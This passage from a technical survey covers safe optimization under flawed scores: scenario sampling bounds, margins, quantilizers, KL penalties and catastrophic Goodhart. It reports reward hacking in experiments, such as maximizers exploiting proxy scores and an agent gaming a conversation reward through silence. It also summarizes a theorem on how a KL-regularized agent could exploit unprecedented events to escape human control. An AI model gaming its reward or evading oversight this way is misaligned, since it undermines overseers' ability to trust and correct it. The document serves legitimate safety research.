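Here *ε* is the permitted probability of a violation, *β* is the probability that the samples lead the engineer to accept a riskier plan, and *d* is the number of variables the optimizer may adjust. For *ε* = 5%, *β* = 10⁻⁶ and *d* = 10, the rule gives 953 samples.

The number of variables matters because it limits how many scenarios can shape the plan. In a convex problem, the scenarios whose removal would improve the solution never outnumber the variables, as *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach* (2020) explains. At most ten of the 953 scenarios therefore determine the chosen plan, and the rest act as a test of it. Nobody knows beforehand which ten will matter, so the theory has to allow for every possible combination. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) gives the sharper condition

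$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta.$$

With one variable, the sum reduces to (1 − *ε*) to the power *N*, the same expression as for a plan fixed in advance.

| How the plan is chosen (5% risk, *β* = one in a million) | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 270 |
| Chosen from a list of a million plans | 539 |
| Optimized over 10 variables, sharper condition | 643 |
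| Optimized over 10 variables, simple rule | 953 |
| Optimized over 100 variables, simple rule | 4,553 |

Giving the optimizer more variables weakens the guarantee, unless the engineer also collects more samples to offset the added freedom to choose. A faster or more thorough solver does not weaken it, because the theory already assumes that the optimizer finds the exact optimum.

*Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox, calculates the risk after the optimizer has found its plan. It uses the number of scenarios, the chosen *β* and the plan's "complexity", which is roughly the number of scenarios needed to reconstruct the plan. A plan with ten variables that depends on only two scenarios can therefore have a lower certified risk than the general rule would give it. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) provides a bound that holds for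 every plan at once. The number of samples it requires grows with 1/*ε*² instead of 1/*ε*, but can be lower when there are many variables. In one example with a 3% risk, it requires fewer samples than the convex rule when there are at least 573 variables.

These guarantees require independent samples from the distribution that will apply when the plan runs. If all the recorded shocks came from slow pumping, even 953 of them would provide no guarantee for fast pumping. The convex rule also doesn't cover most controllers that plan with a neural network, because their optimization problems are seldom convex.

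Repeated planning adds another risk. A controller that makes a new plan every second makes 86,400 plans a day. If each plan has a failure probability *β* of one in a million, the chance that at least one of them exceeds the 5% risk limit could be as high as 8.6%. Lowering *β* to one in a billion reduces that bound to less than 0.01%, and raises the number of samples required for ten variables only from 953 to 1,229.

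### Choosing among treatment strategies

Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, study how to choose a treatment or maintenance strategy under a budget. One rule picks the strategy with the best estimated outcome among those whose estimated average cost fits the budget, which exposes it to the optimizer's curse. The alternative, a chance constraint, admits a strategy only if its estimated probability of exceeding the budget is at most 20%.

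Kim and Jang compared the rules in four environments where they could calculate the true results: a sepsis simulator, a model of tumour growth, a partly synthetic model of intensive care, and engine maintenance. They added 15% random error to the estimates and repeated each test with ten seeds. The rule based on average cost chose strategies whose true average cost exceeded the budget in 5.3% to 15.2% of cases. With the chance constraint, this happened in at most 0.21% of cases.

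Having more candidate strategies made the first rule less reliable. In the sepsis simulator, its violation rate rose from 4.6% with seven candidates to 8.0% with 21. The chance constraint had no violations in either case, and none in the tumour model with 10,000 candidates.

Kim and Jang also prove that, with high probability, the true overrun risk of every admitted strategy is at most *ε* + *δ*, where

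$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\eta)}{2n}}$$

for *M* candidates, *n* independent samples and a failure probability of *η*. In a fifth environment, which used data from a trial of an alcohol-reduction app, there were 17 candidates and 349 participants. With *η* = 5%, *δ* is about 0.10, so a nominal limit of 20% guarantees only about 30%. A thousand times as many candidates would raise *δ* to 0.14.

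Strategies chosen under the chance constraint fell 9.5 to 16.9 percentage points short of the best outcome available within the average-cost budget, compared with 0.4 to 3.5 points for the other rule. Most of this shortfall arose because the chance constraint rejected strategies that fit the budget on average but often exceeded it, not because it guarded against estimation error. When Kim and Jang estimated the sepsis model from data, the shortfall under the chance constraint stayed between about 15 and 16 points even as the data grew.

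Constraint tightening failed to protect the budget when the predictions were sufficiently wrong. In the sepsis simulator, the chance constraint still prevented all violations when the estimates understated every cost by 10%. When they understated every cost by 40%, the optimizer chose an over-budget strategy in 9.2% of cases, and at 50% it did so in 33.1%. In the intensive-care environment, a much smaller average error was enough. One predictor understated costs by only 5.3% on average, but its errors ranged from −28% for some strategies to +79% for another, and the optimizer chose over-budget strategies in 11.7% to 15.0% of cases despite the chance constraint. The average error is a poor guide to this risk because the optimizer can pick the strategies with the most favourable errors.

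The experiments also confirm that errors in the score and in the constraint cause different kinds of harm. Under the average-cost rule, noise in the estimated outcomes raised the shortfall from 0.5 to 3.9 points and happened to reduce violations. Noise in the costs left the shortfall at 0.5 points but increased violations from 12.8% to 14.0%.

### Large margins and rare events

A designer who does not trust the estimated shape of a distribution can use a margin that holds for every shape. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, rely on Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability that a cost *C* exceeds its mean *μ* by *λ* or more using only its standard deviation *σ*:

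$$\mathbb{P}(C-\mu\ge\lambda)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\lambda^2}.$$

For a violation probability of 2%, the average cost must stay seven standard deviations below the limit. A normal distribution would require only 2.05.

Their method, Canary, trains a policy by reinforcement learning under this constraint. They tested it on a simulated walking robot with a limited energy budget, a robot avoiding hazards, and a walk across an icy lake, with 30 training runs for each. On average, the policies violated the true limit 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6% of the time. All runs met the 2% target for the walking robot, and 87% did on each of the other two tasks. A method that estimated the violation probability by counting violations had average violation rates of 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1%. None of its runs met the target on the first two tasks, and 7% did on the third.

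In both robot tasks, the optimizer used up part of the margin, and every run ended in violation of the Cantelli constraint. The constraint required a distance of seven standard deviations from the limit, but the median was 6.1 for the walking robot and 5.0 for the other. Most of these policies still met the 2% target because Cantelli's inequality is so conservative. A margin based on a normal distribution would have been much less safe, since at those distances a normal distribution understated the actual violation rates by factors of about two million and 30,000, respectively.

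This safety greatly reduced the reward. The walking robot earned 81 points under Canary, 203 under the method that counted violations and 1,321 without any constraint. Tangri and Calliess also prove a limit on how far each training update can exceed the constraint, but the limit leaves out the error from estimating costs with a finite number of runs, which an optimizer could exploit.

Very rare violations are hard to control with samples alone. Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, optimized a transportation problem with 1,000 samples, requiring the share of samples with a violation to stay below a target. The plans missed every target stricter than 1%, and their true violation probability never fell below 0.1%, however strict the target. A plan that fails once in 2,000 runs has about a 61% chance of showing no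 failure in 1,000 samples, so the optimizer often cannot tell it from a safe one. Under the simple scenario rule, certifying a risk of 0.1% for ten variables would take 47,632 samples.

### Wider margins, learned limits and recalibration

The obvious response to an error outside the disturbance set is to enlarge the set. In the tank, the margin is twice the largest assumed shock, so allowing for shocks of 0.15 lowers the planned level from 0.8 to 0.7 and restores the guarantee. If the engineer allowed for shocks of 0.5, the controller would be safe but useless, because the margin would take up the whole height of the tank and the feedback would need the pump's full capacity.

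Estimating the set from data instead of guessing also gets harder as the number of uncertain quantities grows. One option is to guard against every probability distribution within a certain distance of the observed data. A common choice is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Liu and colleagues point out that the set must then be large to guarantee that it contains the true distribution. With ten uncertain quantities, halving its radius takes roughly 1,000 times as much data. Deo and Murthy show that several common sets of this kind, including those based on KL divergence, lead to exponentially higher costs as the required reliability approaches certainty. Sets that use more information about the distribution of each quantity avoid most of this increase.

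Another response is to keep the optimizer where the model has been accurate. According to *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Boney and colleagues penalize plans that a network trained on recorded behaviour rates as unusual, while Agrawal and colleagues retrain the world model on deliberately misleading trajectories. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues tried a filter that rejects plans whose predicted states look unfamiliar. Adding it to ordinary CEM in the block-pushing task lowered obstacle violations from 12.0% to 8.9% of steps and departures from the workspace from 41.0% to 32.6%, but the block ended slightly farther from its goal, at 16.0 pixels instead of 14.8. The filter is also a learned model, so a strong enough search might find plans that it wrongly accepts.

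Engineers can also recalibrate the margin with data from the running controller. A single correction may not be enough if the errors differ between plans. When Kim and Jang rescaled each predictor's costs so that their average was correct, the choice of strategy stayed the same for one predictor and got worse for another, because the predictors had misjudged the shape of the upper tail.

Recalibrating the margin also changes the controller's plans, which changes the data for the next recalibration. Suppose the tank's shocks are at most 0.1 while the planned level is 0.75 or lower, but reach 0.15 above that. The engineer sets a margin of 0.2 using early data from low levels, so the controller aims for 0.8 and meets the larger shocks. The engineer then raises the margin to 0.3, and the controller drops to 0.7, where shocks are small. If each update uses only the latest data, the margin returns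 to 0.2 and the tank is again at risk of overflowing. Keeping the old data would hold the level at 0.7, and a margin that varies with the level would allow 0.75. Both methods require measurements of the larger shocks, which occur only at levels above 0.75.

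## What can a capable optimizer do to a quantilizer or a KL penalty when its score is wrong?

Suppose that people doing a job cause a disaster in 1% of cases. A 10% quantilizer based on their behaviour could cause a disaster in 10% of cases, and a 1% quantilizer could cause one every time. A KL-regularized policy with the same divergence as the 10% quantilizer, 2.30 nats, could cause a disaster in 64% of cases.

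These are worst cases, in which the disastrous actions all score very well. If disastrous actions were equally common at every score, a quantilizer's risk would stay at 1%. But disasters often come from cutting corners, which can raise the score. For example, traders who take reckless positions may show the highest profits until the positions fail.

### Harm already in the base distribution

Difficult tasks make this problem worse because ordinary behaviour rarely accomplishes them. Suppose a person's plan for curing a disease would really work with probability *s*, and would only appear to work while doing great harm with probability *d*. A quantilizer strict enough to select only plans that appear to work does harm with probability

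$$\frac{d}{s+d}.$$

The risk depends on how rare harmful plans are compared with successful ones. If *s* is one in a million and *d* is one in ten million, the risk is 9%. If *d* is one in 100,000, the risk is 91%, even though people would hardly ever choose a harmful plan.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, reach a similar conclusion about agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They find that quantilization may be more robust when high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. If 1,000 states truly have high rewards and ten others only appear to, an agent that picks at random among all of them lands in a corrupt state about 1% of the time. A maximizer lands in one every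 time if a corrupt state gives the highest reading.

Any useful guarantee requires some assumption about the errors. Everitt and colleagues prove that if rewards can be corrupt in any way, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each environment with one in which the true rewards are reversed but the readings are the same. A household robot, for example, cannot tell from its readings whether the reward for standing in the shower is false or the reward for baking cakes is.

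### Many decisions

MIRI lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the quantilizer's weaknesses. Consider two games in which an agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and suppose the base distribution is uniform. A 12.5% quantilizer that treats the games separately picks each number from between 0.875 and 1. One that treats them jointly samples from the best 12.5% of pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5.

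Suppose that all the harm comes from pairs in which both numbers are at least 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair once in 64 tries. Separate quantilization produces one every time, so its expected harm is 64 times that of the base distribution. Joint quantilization produces one once in eight tries, so its expected harm is only eight times that of the base distribution. Separate quantilization scores higher on average, 1.875 compared with 1.67, but only because it selects more strongly. A joint quantilizer with the same limit on expected harm, 64 times that of the base distribution, would average 1.88.

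The factors multiply across decisions. Ten decisions, each made by a separate 10% quantilizer, could raise the expected cost by a factor of ten billion. Keeping the total factor at ten over 100 decisions would require a *q* of about 98% for each decision, which discards only the lowest-scoring 2% of actions.

The factor stays at 1/*q* if the total harm is the sum of the harms from each decision. The earlier share-trading example violates this assumption because each trade is harmless and only the pattern of a million trades does damage.

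Joint quantilization avoids the assumption without requiring the agent to write out its whole plan in advance. The agent can sample the first action from the joint distribution, then the second given the first, and so on. But to do this it must know how likely each partial plan is to end up in the top fraction, which is hard to calculate for long tasks.

KL divergence also adds up across tokens. A language model that diverges from its reference by 0.1 nats per token diverges by 100 nats over a 1,000-token response. A model that diverges this much could always write a text that the reference model would write once in 10⁴³ attempts.

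### When imitation or maximization has the better guarantee

The quantilizer's guarantee also depends on which hidden effects are possible. Carey splits an action's true value into its score and a hidden part, which may be positive or negative. He assumes the hidden part averages at least −*k* under the base distribution, so ordinary behaviour isn't too harmful on average. He then asks which strategy guarantees the highest true value.

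| Possible hidden effects | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Benefits of at most *c*, harms of any size | Quantilization |
| Harms of at most *c*, benefits of any size | Imitation or maximization |
| Benefits and harms of any size | Exact imitation |

When hidden benefits cannot exceed *c*, the guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[\text{true value}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[S] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

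The last term is new, because the earlier version allowed no hidden benefits, and it can be large. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, *k* = 0.01 and no hidden benefits, a 10% quantilizer guarantees a value of 0.85. Allowing hidden benefits of up to *c* = 0.1 lowers its guarantee to −0.05. The best choice of *q* rises from 14% to 47%, and the best guarantee drops from 0.86 to 0.63. Once *c* reaches 0.49, imitation is best.

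In the second row of the table, where harm is limited to *c*, an agent that gives up the protection of imitation might as well maximize. A quantilizer drops the actions below its threshold, and those could be the ones whose hidden benefits kept the base distribution's average up. Every remaining action could then carry the full harm *c*, and the highest-scoring action risks no more than that.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score was a poor substitute for the true goal. A car between two hills earned points for being far to the right, and the maximizer parked on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. A one-legged robot called Hopper earned points for leaning forward, and the maximizer made it lean until it fell over. In video pinball, the maximizer used a trick, trapping the ball between two bumpers, that the true goal penalized but the score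 did not.

The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on all three tasks. In Hopper, the 1% quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation, but quantilizers with larger values of *q* hardly improved on it. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too favourable.

The theory didn't predict this pattern. Pinball was the only task in which the hidden part could never be positive, and so the only one with a guarantee. Yet lowering *q* there did not even clearly raise the score. One possible reason is that only 380 games were recorded, so the top 1% would have contained fewer than four. With approximations this rough, the experiment is a weak test of quantilization itself.

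### Very large errors in the score

A KL penalty limits an average, so it is vulnerable to rare but enormous errors in the score. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as the true value plus an error and show that the outcome depends on the error's distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential function as *x* grows. Financial returns are a common example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

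Their construction starts from the base distribution and picks a high threshold *t*. It raises the total probability of all outcomes with an error above *t* to *c*/*t*, for some constant *c*, and scales down the rest to compensate. The average error rises by roughly *c* or more, since a fraction *c*/*t* of the outcomes now have an error of at least *t*. If *T*(*t*) is the base probability of an error above *t*, the divergence is at most about

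$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{T(t)}.$$

For a heavy-tailed error, the logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. The policy's designer can make the constant *c* as large as they like.

Suppose that errors start at 1 and exceed *x* with probability 1/*x*², and let *c* be 10.

| Threshold | Base probability of a larger error | New probability | Average error | Divergence (nats) | Density ratio above the threshold |
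|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base distribution) | – | – | 2 | 0 | – |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 22 | 0.08 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 22 | 0.00015 | 10 million |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the base distribution 99,999 times out of 100,000 and gets its high average from a single response. If the error is unrelated to true value, the score can be arbitrarily high while the true value is no better than without any optimization. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart and prove that the construction also works for a language model that writes its response token by token.

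A 10% quantilizer could not adopt either of these policies because their density ratios are far too high. But it can still lose the benefit of optimizing. As *q* shrinks, actions with huge scoring errors make up more of the top fraction, and under somewhat stronger assumptions the average true value falls back to the base distribution's.

By contrast, raising the average of a light-tailed error, such as a normally distributed one, by 20 standard deviations would take 200 nats of KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. If both are standard normal, the best policy at *β* = 0.5 raises the score by 4, and half of that is real improvement. If the error's standard deviation is three times the true value's, a tenth of any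 gain in the score is real.

It is essential here that the score's error be independent of true quality. Suppose the score is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for ordinary ones, whose quality lies within one standard deviation of the average. With enough noise, the highest scores go to ordinary responses with large positive errors, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality. Stronger optimization then cannot raise true quality more than one standard deviation above the average. Kwa and colleagues use a similar example to show that unbiased scores are not enough.

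They also measured the tails of two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal. Its rewards for 30,000 random token sequences were harder to interpret but consistent with a light tail. They then searched for sequences that Starling would score too highly. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. For the same divergence, a policy could sample only from the top 1 in 600,000 responses, which would raise the average reward far more.

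These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart was not a practical problem for those reward models, which are small and old by current standards. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards do not prove that the errors are independent of quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that optimizing a learned reward far enough lowers the true reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality explains this decline.

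They also partly defend KL penalties. The exploitative policies in their proof are one high-scoring family among many, and training may never find them. With an ordinary penalty, they think the score and the divergence are more likely to both keep growing, which may produce real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence near a fixed target, as some developers do. Once the average score is high, a policy trained this way can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by writing better responses.

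Capping the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart but can introduce a new error. A share-trading agent would have no reason to avoid a huge loss if its reward treated all losses above a certain size as equal.

### Imitators that cannot rule things out

In language-model training, the base distribution is a model's prediction of what people would write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines how this affects safety. Training an imitator keeps KL(person‖imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy‖imitator) small. Safety depends on KL(policy‖person), which can be large even when the other two are small.

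For example, suppose a trusted person would never press a certain button, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and gives pressing it a probability of 1%. A policy that also presses it 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, even though the person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. If the policy may diverge from the imitator by up to 2.30 nats, an optimizer whose score favors pressing the button could press it 64% of the time.

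A better imitator would be more confident about familiar situations but should remain uncertain about new ones. Cohen and colleagues make this precise for Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and favours those with short descriptions. For each hypothesis about the person, another makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts behaviour that earns a nearly maximal score.

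A hypothesis and its twin have agreed on everything so far, so past data cannot distinguish them. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, each twin keeps at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> of the original's weight. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then act as the twins predict, with a total divergence of at most about Δ bits. The extra bits must describe the scoring rule, the event and a target value, so Δ is small when all of these are simple. If Δ is 50 bits, the total divergence is at most about 35 nats, no matter how long the agent continues.

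More training data hardly helps. It makes the simplest unprecedented events more complex, but this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The danger is greatest if escaping human control is the only way to get a nearly maximal score, since the policy could then escape even if no person in the training data would.

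To look for a similar effect in practice, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and supplied the base distribution. After each of the student's replies, the agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 depending on how positive the reply sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

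With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Silence used a lot of the KL budget at first but little once the pattern was established, because Mixtral then assigned high probability to more silence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it was silent only part of the time.

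With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can make certain an event to which the original model gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student, so the agent probably departed further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's prediction of it. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, even though the average divergence per token was lower. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original model's over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

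The experiment confirms that an optimizer can use a small budget to push an imitator into simple behaviour unlike a human's. It doesn't test whether nearly optimal policies are themselves simple, and the theorem's most alarming conclusion depends on that. Mixtral is also far weaker than current models and only loosely comparable to Solomonoff induction. The researchers discarded one of the four 10-nat agents because it had learned too little, which left six agents in total.

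Replacing KL with another distance could make matters worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two policies assign to the same set of outcomes. If the agent may differ from a perfectly trustworthy person by 10% on this measure, it can take the highest-scoring action 10% of the time, even if the person would never take it. A finite KL divergence at least prevents the agent from taking actions the person would never take.

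Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator instead. Their pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any still reasonably plausible hypothesis about the person assigns to it. If one hypothesis predicts a 60–40 split between two actions and another predicts 50–50, the imitator uses 50% and 40%, and requests help from a person with the remaining 10% probability.

If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never overstates how likely the person is to do something. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then also within that budget of the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with a group of models, but would hesitate to rely on that approximation where a catastrophe is possible. The requests for help become rarer over time but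 may remain a burden. Any policy this close to human behaviour may also miss the best superhuman strategies.

### Over-optimization research in 2026

Recent papers have mostly tried to repair the penalty or the score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can give more weight to large density ratios. At the family's extreme, the divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is what a quantilizer caps. The paper finds that a Rényi penalty can reduce catastrophic Goodhart, but the rewards had to be made heavy-tailed artificially, because common open reward models still look light-tailed on familiar prompts.

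One of its methods stretches the rewards with a power function that preserves their order. This would not affect a quantilizer, but a KL-regularized policy would shift towards the responses with the most inflated scores.

The score's errors can also change during training. A reward model learns from people's judgements of certain responses, and it becomes less reliable as the policy starts to write different ones. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyses this shift together with the common practice of estimating the divergence from samples and clipping extreme log-ratios. Clipping can weaken the penalty on responses that training has made much more likely. If the log-ratio is capped at 5, making a response a million times as likely adds no more to the penalty per sample than making it 148 times as likely.

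*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a KL-regularized policy still maximizes the same wrong reward, only within a smaller set of policies, and argues for correcting the reward first.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives one such correction from the KL-regularized objective. If the designer is uncertain about a response's reward *r*, the cautious version of the reward is

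$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr],$$

where the average runs over the possible rewards. For a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, this becomes *μ* − *σ*²/(2*β*). Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and response B has an estimate of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. At *β* = 0.5, A's corrected reward is −1 and B's is 1.75, so the policy favours B. At *β* = 5, the corrected rewards are 2.6 and 1.98, and it favours A. A weaker KL penalty therefore comes with a larger deduction for uncertainty.

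The correction works only for errors that the designer knows might exist. If the designer estimates uncertainty from how much several reward models disagree, a mistake they all share produces no deduction.

### Choosing *q* from evidence

Defenders of quantilization can answer that *q* can be based on tests rather than guessed. Testing the score on ordinary behaviour can establish an upper limit on its average error under the base distribution, and that limit determines how much optimization is safe. Machine-learning researchers call such a limit a generalization bound, because it covers cases beyond those used in training.

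Suppose that scores are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that an error can overstate an action's value by at most 1. The designer draws 10,000 new actions from the base distribution, has people evaluate them carefully, and finds that the score overstates their value by 0.005 on average. A standard inequality then gives 99% confidence that the true average is at most

$$k = 0.005 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{2\times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.020.$$

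For evenly spread scores, the best *q* is √(2*k*), which is 20% here, with a maximum guarantee of 1 − √(2*k*), or 0.80. If a million evaluations gave the same average, *k* would fall to 0.0065, the best *q* to 11%, and the guarantee would rise to 0.89. So better evidence about the score allows stronger optimization, just as a control engineer can use a smaller margin after learning more about a disturbance.

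A more general version of the rule starts from a probability distribution over what people might value and a bound on how badly that distribution predicts their true values for ordinary actions. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across all values consistent with the bound. This policy is often a quantilizer, but it can leave out the highest-scoring actions if their estimates are too uncertain.

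With this rule, nobody has to describe every possible mistake in the score, but the tests must come from the same situations the agent will face. The tests are also likely to miss rare catastrophes. A loss of one million that occurs once in ten million ordinary actions adds 0.1 to the average hidden cost, five times the bound in the example, but a test of 10,000 actions has only a 0.1% chance of including it. The calculation excludes such losses only because it assumes that no error exceeds 1.

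A developer under competitive pressure may also keep lowering *q* below the calculated value, because a slight reduction raises the score immediately and usually causes no visible harm.

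## Which kinds of error does each approach guard against, and what do direct comparisons show?

A quantilizer's guarantee needs only one fact about the score's errors, which is their average under the base distribution. Margins and KL penalties need different facts. Let *c*(*a*) ≥ 0 be the amount by which the score overstates the true value of action *a*. The expected error of a policy *π* is then

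$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]=\sum_a D(a)\cdot\frac{\pi(a)}{D(a)}\cdot c(a),$$

where the fraction is the density ratio. Each method keeps this sum small by combining an assumption about *c* with a limit on the density ratio.

### Four assumptions about the error

If *c* is at most *δ* for every action, the expected error is at most *δ* for any policy, however hard it optimizes, so the density ratio doesn't matter. If the error concerns a limit, a margin of *δ* is enough. If it concerns the score, a hard maximizer picks an action whose value is at most *δ* below the best available, because that action's score is at least as high as the truly best action's value and exceeds its own value by at most *δ*.

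If the designer knows only that the average error is at most *k*, one rare action could account for all of it, with an error as large as *k*/*D*(*a*). For an action that people take one time in a million, a margin large enough to cover that error would be a million times *k*. A quantilizer avoids such margins by capping the density ratio at 1/*q*, which limits the expected error to *k*/*q*.

A designer who knows the mean square of the error can use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It states that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two mean squares. The mean square of the density ratio is 1 + χ², where

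$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,D)=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{D(a)}-1$$

is the chi-squared divergence. Equivalently, 1 + χ² is the average density ratio of the actions that the policy takes. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so a few very large ratios raise it much less.

The assumption that suits a KL penalty concerns the average of exp(*c*/*β*), which grows exponentially with the size of the error *c*. Substituting the error for the score in the earlier solution for the best KL-regularized policy shows that no policy can make E[*c*] − *β*·KL larger than *β* times the logarithm of that average.

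| What the designer knows (averages under the base distribution) | Limit on the expected error | Matching method | Highest chance of one disaster in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* ≤ *δ* for every action | *δ* | Margin of *δ* with a hard maximizer | 100% |
| Average of *c* | E[*c*] / *q* | Quantilizer | 1% |
| Mean square of *c* | √((1 + χ²) · E[*c*²]) | Chi-squared penalty | 9.6% |
| Average of exp(*c*/*β*) | *β* · KL + *β* ln E[exp(*c*/*β*)] | KL penalty | 43% |

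The last column uses the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely actions, one of them disastrous. The quantilizer has *q* = 10%, and the other two policies may diverge from the base distribution as far as it does, with a χ² of 9 or a KL divergence of 2.30 nats. The hard maximizer may take the disastrous action every time, which is acceptable only if the margin covers the harm.

These pairings have a long history in finance. *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis* (Rockafellar, 2018) surveys measures of risk and shows that each corresponds to a worst case over a set of probability distributions. The largest possible loss corresponds to the set of all distributions, and the logarithm of the average exponential loss corresponds to a KL penalty. The average loss in the worst fraction *q* of cases, which Rockafellar calls a superquantile, corresponds to capping the density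 ratio at 1/*q*.

The superquantile gives a tighter limit for quantilizers than *k*/*q*. The earlier heavy-tailed error, which exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*², has an average of 2, so *k*/*q* limits a 10% quantilizer's expected error to 20. The worst tenth of errors averages 6.3, so the expected error cannot exceed 6.3. The mean square and the exponential average of this error are both infinite, so the other two bounds give no finite limit.

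The assumptions also differ in how easily a designer can check them. Suppose one ordinary action in a million has an error of 20*β*, and the rest have none. This raises the average error by 0.00002*β* and the root mean square by 0.02*β*, but adds 6.2*β* to the KL bound. Tests of ordinary behaviour would probably miss such an error. A bound on every action is harder still to establish by testing, because it must also hold for actions nobody has tried. Control engineers can sometimes derive such a bound from physics, such as the maximum flow through a pipe.

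### The best answer to average error

Taylor's quantilizer gives the best guarantee against an adversary who sees the policy and then chooses the score's errors, which can average at most *k*. The proof also allows the agent to do nothing, which is worth zero.

The adversary gains nothing by making an action better than its score, so each true value is *S*(*a*) − *c*(*a*) with *c* ≥ 0. The guaranteed result is proportional to the probability that the agent acts at all, so the agent should act either always or never. Now choose the threshold *t* for which

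$$\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\max(S-t,\,0)\bigr]=k.$$

The left-hand side is the average amount by which scores exceed *t*. The adversary can therefore lower the true value of every action that scores above *t* to *t*. No action then has a true value above *t*, so no policy can guarantee more than *t*.

The quantilizer that samples from the actions above *t* achieves this limit. If those actions hold a fraction *q* of the base probability, their average score is *t* + *k*/*q*, because their excess over *t* adds up to *k*. The quantilizer loses at most *k*/*q* to errors, which leaves at least *t*. If *t* is negative, the agent should do nothing.

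In the earlier example with evenly spread scores and *k* = 0.02, the threshold *t* and the 20% quantilizer's guarantee are both 0.8. For a hard maximizer choosing among 1,000 equally likely actions, the guarantee is about −19, because the adversary can concentrate the whole error on the action the maximizer takes.

The argument also explains why a quantilizer doesn't favour the highest-scoring of its top actions. In the worst case they are all worth the same, so a higher score is no reason to prefer one. If errors were independent of the scores, treating these actions equally would be too cautious, and a policy that favoured the higher-scoring ones could do better.

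### The adversary behind a KL penalty

A KL penalty has a similar interpretation. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves that maximizing a reward minus a convex penalty is equivalent to a game against an adversary who changes the reward and is penalized for doing so. The form of the convex penalty determines the adversary's penalty. For entropy regularization, which is a KL penalty with a uniform base distribution, the adversary's penalty rises exponentially as it lowers a reward.

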